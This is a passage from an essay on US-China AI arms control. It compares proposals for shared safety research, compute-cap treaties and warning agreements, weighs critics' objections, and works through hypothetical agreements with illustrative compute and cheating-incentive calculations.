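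Finally, safety work can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, makes models both better behaved and more useful. Nuclear safety devices did not make weapons more powerful. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a warhead. The United States shared the basic designs of these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

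### Safety work that rivals could share

The example of the locks comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assess four areas of research for four risks of working with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

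| Area | What makes sharing safer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing a training run used does not improve the model. | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what both sides already know. | States can steer standards to favour their own companies. |
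| Shared infrastructure | Some testing software is already public. | Computing clusters and research tools can also serve work on capabilities. |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers reveal little. | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability can also improve it, and tests for cyberattack skills involve secrets. |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols less risky to share than infrastructure and evaluations. By that standard, agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, which the September agreement lacked, would be less risky than exchanging best practices for testing advanced models, as Bessent hopes to do, because testing partly involves evaluations. But they assess only the risks, and the safest topic may not be the most useful.

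Verification research should also appeal to anyone worried about legitimation, because it would prepare the two countries for limits, whereas better testing alone would help each release its next model with more confidence.

### Proposals for outright limits

Some researchers have drafted full treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed partly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical weapons ban. The most detailed proposal is by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

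- nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations;
- training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring;
- any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility;
- countries ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to check.

The limit is below the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so it would stop projects that companies are already planning, whereas many Cold War ceilings allowed planned weapons programs to continue.

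The research ban is meant to prevent diversion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. The ban is also the hardest part of the agreement to enforce and the most troubling, since inspectors would have to interview scientists about their ideas. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding limits later.

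Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He reviewed earlier treaties, including the Washington naval treaty and the ABM Treaty, and found that none specified how to tell when its purpose had been achieved and its limits could be lifted. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization would work out when development would be safe. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests requiring four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre.

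### The critiques in the AI debate

Gray's followers have applied his paradox to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite *House of Cards* and argue that the case for arms control is even weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and expects to cheat while American companies obey the law. They also argue that nobody can inspect or cap AI, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing the inspection argument, which they then edited.

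Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This weakens their claim that AI cannot be capped. Washington can restrict chips because a few companies in a few countries make them, and Scher and colleagues rely on the same concentration to track every new chip. Dodge and Hochberg also report that smuggling and cloud rental already get around American controls. That is a fair warning to anyone designing a treaty, but it applies equally to the export controls they prefer.

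The critics' argument about politics is stronger. Daley, who favours limited monitoring, agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Weisiger similarly argues that in arms control generally, both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement matters, and he does not think they are today. Advocates answer that dangerous competition is why states need arms control, a reply Péczeli (2024) traces to Schelling and Halperin. This establishes that rivals would benefit from an agreement, which Gray never denied, but not that they can reach one.

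Fewer people make the legitimation charge in this debate. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* comes closest to Myrdal, warning that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities". Its author suspects that Washington would use an agreement to keep China behind, whereas Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing would use one to catch up. Either could be right, depending on the terms. A freeze on the number of chips each country owns would preserve the American lead, but a low cap on training runs would set the leader back more.

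Some American proposals would clearly invite Myrdal's criticism. An article in Lawfare proposes a joint US-Chinese laboratory so that both countries obtain transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power between them. The proposal offers other countries much less.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* instead accuses American executives and officials of using the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular buildup. This is close to Kaldor's account of the Cold War, and it counts in favour of talks that ease the rivalry.

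Lonergan defends modest talks by classing the 2026 dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. She does not class it as arms control because it sets no limits and includes no verification. This is a good reply to critics who call the dialogue a failed treaty, but a weaker one to those who say leaders will present it as a substitute for a treaty.

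### Two hypothetical agreements

Suppose the United States and China sign a warning agreement. They share testing protocols, report serious AI incidents to each other within three days and meet every three months. Now suppose they instead sign a cap agreement, which has the same terms plus a three-year ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

| Claim | Warning agreement | Cap agreement |
|---|---|---|
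| Diversion | None, because it limits nothing | Likely, towards data, algorithms and heavier use of finished models |
| Ceiling as target | None | Likely, since the leading developers would train right up to the cap |
| Ratification price | Low if it needs no vote | High, perhaps more military AI or tighter chip controls |
| Bargaining chip | Unlikely | Possible, if officials defend giant data centres as something to trade |
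| Demobilization | The main danger, because leaders could cite the talks against new laws | Possible, though campaigners would have a number to defend |
| Joint management | Weak, unless the two keep warnings from countries at risk | Strong if the cap binds latecomers while the leaders keep their best models |

The cap agreement does worse on almost every claim, yet it could still slow the race far more. Assume that the largest training runs are at the cap when the agreement starts. Without the agreement, developers would quadruple their computing each year and better algorithms would make it three times as productive, a twelvefold yearly gain. After three years, training would be 1,728 times as effective (12 × 12 × 12), or nearly 11 doublings. Under the cap, only the algorithms would improve, for a 27-fold gain, or just under 5 doublings. If diversion raised the yearly gain from algorithms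 from threefold to fourfold, the total would be 64-fold, or 6 doublings. Even then, the cap would have prevented almost 5 of the 11 doublings.

Like the hotline, and for the same reasons, the warning agreement falls easily within the middle band, where an agreement is both possible and useful. The cap agreement is harder to place. It would be useful now, but whether it is possible depends on how much a government thinks it could gain by cheating.

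Coe and Vaynman's model shows why. In the battleship example, the cheater stood to gain 60, and about a 5% chance of detection in each period was enough to deter it. If a government believes that a secret training run would bring a lasting lead, its gain might be 180, and the required chance of detection rises to about 37%. If the run could also be finished quickly, with a 30% chance of success in each period, the temptation to cheat is 53 (0.3 × 180 − 1). The most the cheater can lose is the agreement's whole benefit of 20, so no amount of inspection would make the agreement hold. These numbers are hypothetical, but a cap seems to depend as much on persuading leaders that a lead would not be decisive as on better monitoring.

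To answer the critics, the warning agreement would need:

- an expiry date, with renewal only if talks on limits have begun, so that it cannot replace them indefinitely;
- a statement that it does not affect either country's freedom to pass stricter laws;
- published counts of incidents, which would give campaigners evidence;
- joint research on verification, and no exchange of techniques that draw out a model's full abilities.

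Gray's followers would probably accept the last condition and object to the first, which would turn a warning channel into negotiations.

The agreed cap would have to fall by two-thirds each year to cancel the expected gains from algorithms, reaching about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, close to what DeepSeek used for R1. Otherwise the two countries would have to restrict research. China would need something in return for accepting a limit while behind, such as access to better chips inside monitored data centres. Daley adds that the parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Both governments could also publish their planned spending on military AI before the talks began, so that anyone could later see how much ratification had added to it.

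Scher and colleagues hope that measures like the warning agreement will lead to limits like the cap. The 1963 test ban, which also promised further talks, is a discouraging precedent. An expiry date would at least force the two governments to decide publicly whether to go further.
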